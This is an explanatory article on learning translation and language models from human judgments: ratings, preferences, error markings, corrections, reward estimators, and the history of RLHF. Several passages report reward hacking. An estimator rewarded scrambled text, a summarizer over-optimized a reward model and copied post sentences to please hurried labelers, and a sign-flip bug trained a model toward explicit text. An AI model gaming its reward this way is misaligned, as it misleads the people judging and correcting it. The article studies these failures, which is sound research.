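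Dropping inconsistent raters raised alpha for the five-point ratings from 0.28 to 0.51 but brought little benefit, possibly because the estimator learned from averages, which are more reliable than single ratings. A standard formula for the reliability of an average of k ratings is kα / (1 + (k − 1)α). For these ratings, it gives 0.86 for all 16 raters and 0.89 for the best 8. For preferences, it gives roughly 0.81 for all 14 raters and 0.76 for the best 5, so losing nine raters outweighed the greater consistency of the rest. Most of eBay's titles had only one rating, so averaging could not help with them.

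For the same reason, standardizing probably mattered little for training in this study. Every rater judged the same translations, so a strict rater lowered all the averages by the same amount, and rescaling then removed that shift. Standardizing would matter much more on a website, where a strict reader might rate one translation and a generous reader another. But estimating each reader's mean would require several ratings from that reader.

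### Training the translation system

The researchers started with a system trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs of general text and aimed to adapt it to TED talks. They used the human feedback in two ways. In the first, they trained the system directly on the 800 logged translations and their average ratings, using the reweighted objective from the work on deterministic logs. In the second, the system sampled five new translations of each TED sentence, and the estimator scored them all. The researchers subtracted the running mean from these rewards, as in ordinary bandit learning.

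| Training | Human feedback | Scores computed from references |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Directly on the 800 logged translations | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| With the estimator trained on preferences | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| With the estimator trained on ratings or scores | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| With a fresh score for every sampled translation | | 32.5 |

The figures are BLEU scores on 6,750 TED sentences. Scores on two other automatic measures, METEOR and BEER, also improved. Training on 153,000 TED reference translations raised BLEU to 34.3. The best result with human ratings closed about 15% of the gap between the starting model and that score, while unlimited scores from a program closed 75%. Using only the ratings of the 8 most consistent people again gave a BLEU score of 28.1.

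The estimator had learned from fairly ordinary translations, so its rewards for unusual ones could be badly wrong. At eBay, a similar estimator had given high rewards to scrambled text. The researchers therefore had to keep the sampled translations close to the system's best output, and they did this by setting the sampling temperature to 0.5. If a sentence involves 20 choices between a word with a probability of 0.9 and another with 0.1, this reduces the chance of choosing the less likely word at least once from 88% to 22%.

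Less exploration also makes it harder to discover better translations, but the starting system may not need much exploration when the text is unfamiliar. In later TED simulations by Kiegeland and Kreutzer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised the final BLEU from 22.6 to 23.8, while increasing it to 1.2 lowered BLEU to 21.6.

### What the 800 rated translations contributed

The system improved by over one BLEU point, which Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler present as the result of ratings of only 800 translations. But the estimator used to train it had also learned from 90,000 translations scored with sentence-BLEU, a sentence-level version of the metric that improved. In the dissertation, Kreutzer explains that these translations were partly meant to keep the estimator consistent with BLEU, since the eBay estimator had diverged from it.

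The researchers do not report training an estimator on the automatic scores alone, which would have shown how much the human ratings added. They also did not shuffle the ratings among the translations, a test they had run on eBay's star ratings. Other researchers could still run both tests, because the ratings are public in Heidelberg University's *HumanMT* collection.

The final system reached 28.1 with the human ratings and 28.2 when the researchers replaced them with sentence-BLEU scores for the same 800 translations. Human ratings may be nearly as useful as perfectly consistent scores. But the results would also be this close if most of the improvement came from the 90,000 automatic examples and the other 800 had little effect. The researchers found that 80% was the best share for the automatic examples. This would suggest that the human ratings helped if the researchers had also tried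 100%, but they do not list the shares they tried.

The sharpening that Choshen and colleagues found with constant rewards is another possible explanation, but an unlikely one. Constant rewards hardly helped when Kiegeland and Kreutzer adapted a system to TED talks, and training on the system's own translations of the new sentences didn't help much either. The estimator's rewards must therefore have contained some useful information, whether it came from people or from sentence-BLEU.

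The clearest evidence that the human ratings helped is the smaller gain of half a point from direct training, which used no estimator and no automatic examples. Equal rewards have no effect under the reweighted objective, so the system could improve only through differences between the ratings. Even this gain depended indirectly on references, because half of the logged translations came from the system trained on 153,000 TED references. Raters slightly preferred that system's output, and the general system moved toward it by learning from their ratings. A service without references for its new domain would have no better system to supply such translations.

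The feedback was also more expensive than one would expect from the number 800. Sixteen people each rated 1,000 items, including repeats, for a total of 16,000 ratings. At the Mechanical Turk prices for judging and translating, these would cost as much as translating 600 sentences, more than enough to buy a reference for each of the study's 400 source sentences. The researchers needed many ratings per translation to measure reliability, but a company that only wanted to train a system would not.

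Rating more translations fewer times each might have worked better. Perfectly consistent scores for the 800 translations led to almost the same BLEU as human ratings, while fresh scores for every sampled translation added more than 4 points. At this scale, the number of rated translations limited learning more than the noise in the ratings did. The 16 people could have rated 12,800 different translations once each with less effort than they spent. Each translation's score would have been less reliable, but the estimator would have been trained on many more kinds of errors.

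This also weakens the researchers' argument that more reliable feedback leads to better translation. Standardized ratings were more reliable than preferences and led to a better system, but dropping half the raters increased reliability much more and did not improve BLEU. Kreutzer later wrote that the general relation between reliability and improvement remained open, and that even reliable ratings can mislead a system if they are inaccurate. No one asked the raters to judge the final translations, so we don't know whether they would have noticed the extra BLEU point.

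### Do the results favor ratings in general?

Training on ratings led to a BLEU score 0.3 points higher than training on preferences did. Each score is an average of three training runs that varied by 0.1 points or less, so the difference is probably not due to random variation between runs. Repeating the training doesn't account for the larger sources of chance, such as which students took part and which sentences they judged.

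The comparison also changed several things at once. Different people gave the ratings and the preferences. Both groups read the same amount of text, but the rating group scored 800 translations individually, while the preference group chose between the two translations in each of 400 pairs. The estimators used different losses and different automatic training examples. The researchers could have separated some of these effects by training a preference estimator on preferences inferred from the five-point ratings. If that estimator had done as badly as the one trained on direct preferences, the likely cause would have been the loss rather than the way people gave their judgments.

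How the rewards were used in training may also have favored ratings. The running mean is the same for every sentence, but the preference estimator can give high rewards for one sentence and low rewards for the next even when the translations are equally good. The system would then reinforce all five translations of the first sentence and discourage all five of the second, which adds noise. Subtracting each sentence's average reward over its five translations would have prevented this.

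Unlike many of eBay's shoppers, the students could read both languages, had agreed to take part and judged only the translation. Their instructions were no more precise than eBay's request to "rate this translation", so the setting probably mattered more than the wording. Their ratings show that people can judge translations usefully under good conditions, but the study did not test whether a service could create those conditions for its users.

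The study is more convincing as a warning against assuming that preferences are always better. Ratings have practical advantages that don't depend on this sample. They can be standardized for each person, they distinguish a pair of good translations from a pair of bad ones, and they suit the bandit setting. Preferences are better at exposing omissions, and the raters repeated them somewhat more consistently. The comparison could turn out differently with shorter sentences, other languages or better translation systems, whose outputs would often be too similar to rank and too good to separate on a five-point scale.

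## Feedback on parts of a translation

A single rating doesn't show which words in a translation were wrong. Several groups tried to solve this by having people judge parts of the output.

In the earlier example, a score slightly below the mean counted equally against all five words of "heavy storm over the capital". If a reader instead marks "storm" as the error, each word can have its own weight δ_t in the update:

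Σ δ_t ∇log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

| Word | Sentence score minus mean | Marking, weights 1 and 0 | Marking, weights 0.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| heavy | −0.06 | 1 | 0.5 |
| storm | −0.06 | 0 | −0.5 |
| over | −0.06 | 1 | 0.5 |
| the | −0.06 | 1 | 0.5 |
| capital | −0.06 | 1 | 0.5 |

With the weights in the last column, only "storm" becomes less probable. In the three-candidate example, "thunderstorm" is the only alternative after "heavy", so it gains the probability that "storm" loses, even though the reader never wrote "thunderstorm". A learned critic has to infer such differences between words from many ratings. Marking is still a form of bandit feedback because the reader doesn't supply a correct translation.

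### Highlighting the good parts

eBay's researchers studied markings in the same year as the star ratings. Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed that users highlight a correct stretch of a translation, or chunk. They thought that people who know only the target language could do this, perhaps with help from a product picture, and that their answers would vary less than star ratings. Highlighted words get a weight of 1 and all others 0, so the system ignores errors instead of penalizing them. The wrong words still form part of the context for the words that follow.

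No dataset of such highlights existed, so the researchers simulated them. The starting system translated 800,000 German and 1.5 million English sentences from the new domain. A program then compared each translation with a hidden reference translation and highlighted the longest run of words they shared. In the storm headline, it would highlight "over the capital" and give "heavy" no credit. The table gives BLEU scores.

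| Training on the new domain | German to English | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| Own translations, no feedback | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| Best sentence-level feedback | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Highlighted chunks | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| References | 34.3 | 42.6 |

Chunk-level feedback beat sentence-level feedback by 0.7 and 2.6 points. But nearly half of the improvement in both languages came from self-training, in which the system trains on its own translations as if they were correct. The sentence-level methods in the comparison were also weak. They used a smoothed score or a yes/no rule as a weight and never penalized bad translations. The average-reward baseline, which does penalize them, had added a point or more in earlier simulations of domain adaptation.

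Rewarding a good chunk in one sentence can improve the translation of others. The system trained without feedback translated "Die Krise ist vorüber" (the crisis is over) as "The crisis is above all". In nine training sentences where "vorüber" meant "over", the starting system had translated the word correctly three times. Rewards for chunks such as "is over" were apparently enough for the system trained with feedback to translate the sentence correctly.

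Petrushkov and colleagues also simulated careless users. Failing to highlight a quarter of the correct words did no harm in Spanish (38.9 BLEU), but highlighting wrong words did. BLEU fell to 38.1 when 10% of the highlighted words were wrong, and to 35.6, no better than self-training, when 50% were wrong. An interface should therefore encourage people to highlight only the words they are sure are correct.

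### Marking errors or correcting them

In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) tested markings with ten students who had native German and advanced English. Eight of them were training as translators or interpreters. Each student worked on 300 machine-translated sentences from English TED talks, marking errors in 100, correcting 100 and choosing between the two methods for the rest.

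Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. The difference, estimated with a statistical model, was 42 seconds, which implies roughly 10 seconds for marking and 50 for correcting. At 10 seconds each, one person would need more than 4,000 hours to mark the 1.5 million sentences in eBay's simulation. Corrections took 0.6 clicks or keystrokes per character and markings 0.03. The paper's conclusion that markings took "several orders of magnitude" less effort is exaggerated, since even the number of actions differs only by a factor of 20.

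The two methods also led to different judgments. The students left 26% of sentences unmarked but only 0.3% uncorrected, often rewriting translations that were already acceptable. They also missed errors that read smoothly. For example, the system changed the software name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the corrected version kept the mistake. Markings can't record missing words, such as when the system left out "ordinarily".

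Students agreed less on markings than on corrections. The researchers converted both to the share of words a student marked or changed, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.20 for markings and 0.54 for corrections. The value for markings is close to the 0.23 for raw five-point ratings in the controlled study, though the texts and people were different. This does not support eBay's expectation that markings would vary less than ratings.

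The researchers then adapted an English-to-German system to the talks with just over 1,000 sentences of each kind of feedback.

| Training | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 23.9 | 58.6 |
| Corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 57.9 |
| Markings, weights 1 and 0 | 24.4 | 57.5 |
| Markings, weights 0.5 and −0.5 | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Random markings | 24.1 | 58.1 |
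| Markings reduced to one score per sentence | 24.5 | 57.6 |

A fifth of the corrections took about as long to produce as all the markings, so markings improved BLEU more for the same effort. Three bilingual raters found little difference between the final systems. They judged 64% of translations from the system trained on markings, and 65% from the one trained on corrections, to be at least as good as those from the starting system.

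In the last row of the table, giving every word in a sentence the same weight lost only 0.1 BLEU points, so marking which words were wrong seems to have made little difference. However, the formula printed for this test gives more weight to sentences with more errors, which makes the result hard to interpret.

Self-training may explain much of the improvement. The students left most words unmarked, so training on markings mostly reinforced the system's own output. The random markings covered half of all words, which would have largely cancelled this effect, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of where the markings fall. Kreutzer and colleagues do not report a run in which every word had the same positive weight.

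### Choosing the feedback by its cost

A year earlier, Kreutzer and Riezler (2019), in *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, had compared several kinds of feedback with self-training, but only in simulation. A second network, the regulator, looks at each source sentence and its translation and decides whether to ask for a correction, ask for markings or let the system train on its own output. One version could also skip the sentence. After each batch of 32 sentences, the regulator receives a reward for each choice:

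r = improvement in BLEU on held-out text / (cost of the feedback + 1)

A correction takes one unit of human effort for each character edited, a marking takes one for each word clicked, and self-training takes none. In one of the paper's examples, a correction takes 59 units, so it would have to improve the system 60 times as much as self-training to earn the same reward. In another, a marking takes 9 units and would have to improve the system 10 times as much as self-training.

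The table shows the results of adapting a German-to-English system to TED talks. A program derived all the feedback and costs from references.

| Feedback | Total cost | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | | 24.84 |
| Corrections only | 417,000 | 25.60 |
| Markings only | 32,000 | 25.10 |
| Self-training only | 0 | 25.33 |
| Regulator: corrections or markings | 88,000 | 25.27 |
| Regulator: the same plus self-training | 18,000 | 25.23 |
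| Regulator: the same plus skipping | 68,000 | 25.23 |

The regulator with three options reduced human effort by a factor of 23 compared with corrections and kept about half of the gain. But self-training alone, which needs no human effort, did slightly better on these test sentences. The regulator also didn't learn which sentences needed help. It behaved much like a simple rule that, three quarters of the time, uses the kind of feedback with the highest reward so far and otherwise picks another at random.

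The regulator's advantage was clearer on literary books, where the references were less literal. A regulator that was trained on the talks and chose between corrections and markings reached 15.00 BLEU, compared with 14.87 for corrections alone and 14.73 for self-training. The regulators also beat a standard method that requests corrections for the sentences the system is least certain about.

Counting clicks and keystrokes understates the effort of marking, because a person must read both sentences before clicking anything. In the later study with students, markings took a twentieth of the actions but a fifth of the time. Kreutzer and Riezler suggested estimating effort from data in a field study.

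### Yes-or-no questions about a map query

The most successful use of real human feedback on parts of an output came from the semantic parsing of questions into database queries. *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (Lawrence and Riezler, 2018) uses OpenStreetMap, a map database maintained by volunteers. Few people can write queries for it, and checking the answers is no easier. For example, a user can't readily tell whether the answer to "How many hotels are there in Paris?" is right, because the database lists 951 of them.

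The researchers converted each query into a short form of statements, which the user marks "Yes" or "No". For a query that searches in Paris, the form lists "Paris" as the town. There are eight types of statement, with explanations of the map's technical labels. A program then links each answer to the query words that produced the statement and gives those words a reward of 1 or 0.

Nine recruited users filled in forms for 995 queries from a parser trained on 2,000 examples. They took 16.4 seconds per query on average, and less than 10 seconds for almost three quarters of the queries. Each query had only one judge, as it would in a running service. The log was also deterministic.

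The table gives F1, which combines the share of questions the parser answers correctly with the share of its answers that are correct. A program compared the 22,765 queries in the simulated log with the correct queries.

| Training | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parser | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Only queries that were entirely correct | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| One reward per query, reweighted | 58.01 | 62.91 |
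| One reward per word, reweighted | 58.44 | 64.41 |

With human feedback, word-level rewards improved the parser by one point, significantly more than training on the 531 entirely correct queries. Word-level rewards beat a single reward per query by 0.4 points, and by 1.5 points with the larger log. A query with one wrong label gets a reward of 0 as a whole, but most of its words are right, and word-level rewards let the parser learn from them.

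eBay's star ratings had about 70 times as many rated items and improved nothing. The form probably worked better because each question had a definite answer. A query either searches in Paris or it doesn't, whereas two competent translators may disagree about whether "storm" is an error. The users had also agreed to take part and couldn't confuse the query with a product.

### What each kind of feedback costs

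| Feedback | Skill needed | Time per item | Gain with human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | both languages | one choice after reading | 0.5 BLEU from 800 translations, 16 ratings each |
| Error marking | both languages | about 10 seconds | 0.7 BLEU from 1,042 sentences |
| Correction | both languages, plus writing skill | about 50 seconds | 0.7 BLEU from 1,035 sentences |
| Form for a map query | no query language | 16.4 seconds | 1.0 F1 from 995 queries |

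The gains come from different systems and tests, so only those from markings and corrections can be compared directly. Markings seem better if the main concern is annotators' time. Corrections can restore missing words, and translators who correct output as part of their job produce them without extra work. *StalePO* (2026) trains translation models with token-level preferences from such old corrections. The comparison doesn't include a measured time for ratings, but people have to read the same text whether they rate it or mark it, so clicking a few words may add only a few seconds.

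### Professional error annotations

Since 2020, the yearly WMT evaluations have produced many error annotations as a by-product. Professional translators mark each error in the competing systems' output and label it minor or major. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) trained directly on about 28,000 annotated English-to-German translations and 31,000 Chinese-to-English ones.

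Penalizing every word in a marked passage can harm a translation system. Suppose the system wrongly writes "a blessing in disguise" and builds the last word from two pieces, "dis" with a probability of 0.4 and "guise" with 0.99. Only "dis" was a mistake, because "guise" is the right way to continue it. A common penalty for unwanted words, −log(1 − p), lowers a piece's score before normalization in proportion to its probability p, so it would lower the score of "guise" more than twice as much as that of "dis".

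Zhang and colleagues at Google instead apply the penalty to the probability of the whole passage, here 0.4 × 0.99. The push on "dis" is then about 0.39, and the push on "guise" is only 0.007. Their method trains normally on words before the first error and ignores correct words after it, because they follow text that the system should no longer produce.

On MetricX, an automatic measure where lower is better, the English-to-German system improved from 4.20 to 2.94. Ordinary training on the same translations reached 3.57, and learning from preferences between whole translations reached 3.79. More than half of the advantage over ordinary training came from ignoring the words after an error. For Chinese to English, learning from preferences did about as well on MetricX but much worse on a second measure. There was no human evaluation, and MetricX was trained on the same annotations.

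### Rewards from automatic error detectors

Other researchers have replaced the annotators with a program, so that the system can get word-level rewards for new translations. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) uses xCOMET, a model that predicts which passages contain errors and how severe the errors are. A correct word gets a reward of 8, and words in minor, major and critical errors get 4, 2 and 1.

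Professional translators scored the results from 0 to 100. Word-level and sentence-level rewards did about equally well on the short sentences of an older test set. On a newer set with longer texts, word-level rewards led to scores 2.3 points higher, with the clearest gains on long inputs. One would expect this if a single score for a whole text becomes less informative as the text gets longer.

The results depended heavily on the choice of weights. In English-to-French tests, training with the standard severity penalties of 0, −1, −5 and −25 scored no better than supervised training on the main neural quality measure. Even with the better weights, chrF, which counts shared character sequences, fell by more than 7 points while BLEU rose. The researchers could explain this conflict only tentatively.

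The detector can also be wrong. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) reports that a major weakness of xCOMET is its tendency to predict too many errors, so a system trained with it may lose reward for correct words. Newer language models are better detectors. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found 72% of the serious errors in a set of human annotations, compared with 65% for a human annotator, and had slightly higher precision. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) tested other models and found that people agreed more with each other (an F1 of 0.51 for the marked passages) than with the models (0.39 to 0.44). Even the human figure is low, so a detector that performed as well as people would still give debatable rewards for many words.

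Current reinforcement learning for translation often goes back to one score per output. GRPO, a common method, samples several translations of a sentence, compares each score with the group's average, and gives every word in a translation the same credit. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) argues that translation needs finer signals than this "bandit reward" and trains a model to score individual tokens. *PAMT* (2026) adds a reward for each step of the output, based on how much the step helps a second model predict the reference, and divides that reward equally among the step's words.

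*PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single score but makes it easier to trace to particular words. The model writes eight translations of a sentence and then edits each one in eight ways. Edits of one draft differ in only a few places, which narrows down the words that could explain a difference in score. With an 8-billion-parameter model translating English into Finnish, this method reached 76.5 on xCOMET, a metric that was not part of the reward, compared with 69.8 for an earlier GRPO method trained on the same amount of data.

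## What later reward learning from human judgments kept and changed

Developers now routinely train language models on human judgments, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the model learns to raise the predicted score. The Heidelberg researchers combined nearly the same parts for translation in 2018, but judging by the citations, language-model researchers took the design mainly from other work.

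### Who cited whom

Learning a reward from people predates both lines of work. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone trained software agents with human reinforcement in 2009, and in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* cites both, and its loss for pairwise preferences follows Christiano's. The main difference is that all its human judgments were collected before training, whereas the earlier systems collected feedback during training.

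OpenAI's researchers brought the method to language models in three papers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) mentions two of the translation studies among related work. It describes Nguyen's simulation as training on BLEU with error models that imitate people, and lists the controlled rating study among experiments that used human evaluations as rewards. But it credits other researchers for the parts of its own method: Christiano for the question put to raters, and Natasha Jaques, who had worked on music and dialogue, for the penalty for straying from the starting model.

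*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) cites the eBay study in a list of fields where researchers had used human feedback as a reward. The list also includes Bahdanau's translation work, although that work used BLEU. The paper classifies Nguyen's simulation with work that used automatic metrics. It ends by naming machine translation as a task that could use its method in future, although it had drawn on earlier work in that field.

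Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) make the strongest claim of influence in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They write that the work on summaries was "influenced by" human-feedback research in six fields, including translation and semantic parsing. They cite the eBay study and Lawrence and Riezler's study of map queries, but don't name any technique that came from these fields. Neither this paper nor the one by Ziegler and colleagues cites the 2015 bandit algorithm or its neural version.

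The translation researchers therefore anticipated much of RLHF. The later authors knew some of this work, but nothing in these papers suggests that they adopted a particular method from it. Both groups could have reached similar designs from the same older sources.

| Element | Translation studies, 2015–2018 | OpenAI's language models, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | a program, a log or a reward estimator | a reward model |
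| Baseline | running mean, or a critic | learned estimate for each position |
| Limit on drift | low sampling temperature, early stopping | penalty for leaving the starting model |
| Human judgments | mostly single ratings | choices and rankings |
| Collection | once, in advance | during training, later in batches |
| Raters | shoppers or students | paid contractors with quality checks |

### A reward model in the reader's place

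Ouyang and colleagues call their training setup a "bandit environment". It follows the 2015 protocol, except that a neural network provides the reward, so the model can try millions of responses without anyone having to read them.

That network is a version of the 2018 reward estimator that starts with much more prior training. The estimator had to learn two languages and how to judge translation quality from 800 rated translations and 90,000 automatic scores. OpenAI's reward models began as language models already trained on large amounts of text, and the researchers replaced only the last layer with one that outputs a number.

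Later projects also had far more judgments. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced 6 to 36 comparisons. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them together as independent examples, the reward model overfitted after one pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

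Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If something similar holds for translation, the 2018 estimator may have been limited as much by its small, untrained network as by the small number of ratings.

Some tasks need few judgments. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the most cheerful of four continuations of a story. After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. The Heidelberg study had used 16,000 ratings for a gain of about one BLEU point. But a language model can already write cheerful prose and only has to do so more often, whereas a translation system may not have learned the right word.

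OpenAI updated its models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a refinement of the policy gradient. PPO makes several updates from the same samples, and removes the incentive to move a probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%. It also subtracts from each reward an estimate of the reward expected at that point in the text, as Nguyen's system did with its critic. Ouyang and colleagues started the network that makes this estimate as a copy of the reward model.

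### Staying near the starting model

A reward model is reliable only for text resembling what its raters judged. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward r of each output:

R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here π is the current model, ρ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an output is ten times as probable under π as under ρ, the penalty lowers its reward by 2.3β. With this penalty, the best possible model gives each output a probability proportional to ρ(y | x) exp(r / β).

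Suppose a reward model correctly gives "heavy storm" 0.5 and "heavy thunderstorm" 0.8, but gives "bad weather" 0.9 instead of its true reward of 0.2. The table shows the best model for several values of β, with its average reward according to the reward model and its true average reward.

| Penalty | Heavy storm | Heavy thunderstorm | Bad weather | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
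| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.560 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.571 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.572 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.514 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.200 |

As the penalty weakens, the estimated reward keeps rising, while the true reward improves a little and then collapses. Stiennon and colleagues found this pattern with real summaries. Labelers liked the summaries better after light optimization but less after stronger optimization, even though the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually, people tended to reject the summaries that the reward model scored highest. At eBay, estimated reward had also risen without any improvement in the translations.

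The Heidelberg researchers had used a low sampling temperature to guard against this danger, but that only keeps samples close to the system's current most probable output, which can change a lot over thousands of updates. The penalty limits total drift because it measures distance from a fixed reference. Ziegler and colleagues used both a low temperature and the penalty.

Even with the penalty, InstructGPT's training lowered its scores on several standard tests, including one of French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates on the original training text greatly reduced these drops.

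### Why OpenAI dropped ratings

Ziegler and colleagues had first asked labelers to rate each text from 1 to 10. They noted that a rating contains, at best, more information than a choice, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, so the ratings needed standardizing. Many ratings fell on one or two values, such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Ratings also drifted during training because labelers adjusted to the model's changing output.

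The Heidelberg study's raters judged a fixed set of translations, so it did not have to deal with drift in their standards. A service that collected star ratings for months while updating its system would have to. If readers gradually came to expect more, the same translation could get four stars in January and three in June, and standardizing each reader's ratings over the whole period would not correct this. Asking readers to choose between two outputs shown together avoids this problem because the choice doesn't depend on a stable scale.

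These reasons are sensible, but they come from practical experience, not a measured comparison. Ziegler and colleagues did report that choices were almost as useful as numbers on synthetic tasks, where the numbers had no human inconsistency. OpenAI also kept using ratings to evaluate finished models. Stiennon's labelers scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. They gave the best model's summaries a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for summaries written by the posts' authors.

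### Did anyone check the raters?

In their 2020 survey, Kreutzer and colleagues complained of "blanket statements" about the advantages of pairwise comparisons. They wrote that researchers had promoted preference learning for summarization and language models without evaluating how reliable the signal was, and cited the papers by Ziegler and Stiennon as examples.

Taken literally, this is wrong, because both papers report how often raters agreed. The table adds a rough correction for the agreement expected by chance (25% with four options and 50% with two), which puts the results on the same scale as kappa.

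| Task | Who was compared | Agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cheerful of four texts (Ziegler) | two labelers | 38% | 0.17 |
| Best of four summaries (Ziegler) | two labelers | 46% | 0.28 |
| Best of four summaries (Ziegler) | two authors | 61% | 0.48 |
| Better of two summaries (Stiennon) | two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| Better of two summaries (Stiennon) | labeler and researcher | 77% | 0.54 |
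| Responses to prompts (Ouyang) | two training labelers | 73% | 0.45 |

(Ziegler's figures come from the appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labelers.)

In 2019, agreement among labelers was about as low as among the Heidelberg students who had compared translations (alpha = 0.24). By 2020, the corrected figure was roughly twice as high. Stiennon and colleagues had written detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and given labelers regular feedback. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors had to pass a screening test. But unscreened labelers who had supplied no training data still agreed with each other 77% of the time, so screening may have mattered less than the task and the instructions. The comparison with the students is loose because the texts, the options and the formulas differ.

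Kreutzer and colleagues had a stronger case about what these papers left out. None of the papers tested whether ratings would have been more consistent than comparisons under the same conditions, or whether more consistent judgments led to a better model. Later evidence from translation favors comparisons, at least for detailed evaluation. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* reported higher agreement when annotators saw two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one translation at a time.

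Agreement among raters also doesn't show that they are judging the right thing. Ziegler's labelers preferred the model's summaries of online posts to human ones 96% of the time. The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the post, and 71% of its summary sentences were copies. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labelers in a hurry could check for it quickly. On this task, two labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38% of the time. The samples are too small to be sure of the difference, but it is what we would expect if the labelers shared a shortcut. eBay's shoppers may have had a similar problem if they were rating the product rather than the translation.

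### Collecting judgments during training

A reward model that learned only from the starting model's output can score the trained model's later output inaccurately. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether collecting judgments of the latest output throughout training would fix this. It made no difference for cheerful or descriptive stories. For summaries of online posts, people preferred the model trained with these newer judgments 64% of the time (71% according to the paper's introduction), although both models used 60,000 labels.

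But live collection was hard to manage. A bug in any part of the system stopped the whole process, and by the time quality checks identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The researchers recommended working in batches instead, and Stiennon and colleagues did so.

A 2019 bug illustrates why translation researchers had advised against updating a public service live. A code change reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Labelers were following instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only such continuations, in fluent English. Only paid labelers saw this output, but a translation website would have shown it to customers.

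Researchers have also continued to train models from old logs. Bhargava and colleagues used their estimates from logged rankings to train new models directly, with a penalty for diverging from the model that produced the log, and got results comparable to those of standard RLHF. Their doubly robust estimator has the same structure as the 2017 objective for translation logs.

The question of cost that motivated the translation work is still open for summaries. Labelers spent thousands of hours on Stiennon's training set. The researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human-written summaries for comparison, so their results don't show whether the money would have been better spent on those.

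### Translation metrics as reward models

Machine translation researchers have since adopted learned rewards, usually without collecting feedback from users. The rewards come from automatic metrics trained on the human judgments from WMT's yearly evaluations. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes COMET, one of the best-known of these metrics. One network turns the source, the translation and a reference into vectors, and a second network uses them to predict the score that human annotators would give. Some of the human scores are ratings on a continuous scale, and others are calculated from errors that annotators marked.

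Other versions of these metrics need no reference. *COMET-poly* (2025) defines their task, quality estimation, as predicting a person's rating of one translation between 0% and 100%. The 2018 reward estimator did the same. The Heidelberg researchers said at the time that nobody had yet used quality estimation to train translation systems directly, mainly because it was meant to predict how much editing a translation would need.

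Metrics trained on human judgments are now a common source of rewards. *R1-T1* (2025) uses COMET scores as rewards in a policy-gradient method with a baseline. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes training with several metrics at once. One of them, MetricX, predicts a penalty between 0 and 25 for the whole translation. Another, a fine-tuned language model, marks individual errors, which gives each word its own reward. Neither uses a reference translation.

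The gains on automatic measures can be very large. Shen and colleagues, whose method edits each draft in several ways, trained on only 7,000 English–Finnish sentence pairs. The reward was the sum of COMETKiwi, which scores a translation without a reference, and chrF++, which counts the character and word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The table gives results on a standard test set, with the much larger GPT-5.2 for comparison.

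| System | chrF++ | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 43.3 | 61.8 | 66.7 |
| Earlier reinforcement learning method | 44.5 | 72.4 | 78.8 |
| With edited drafts | 46.6 | 79.1 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.6 | 86.5 | 96.0 |

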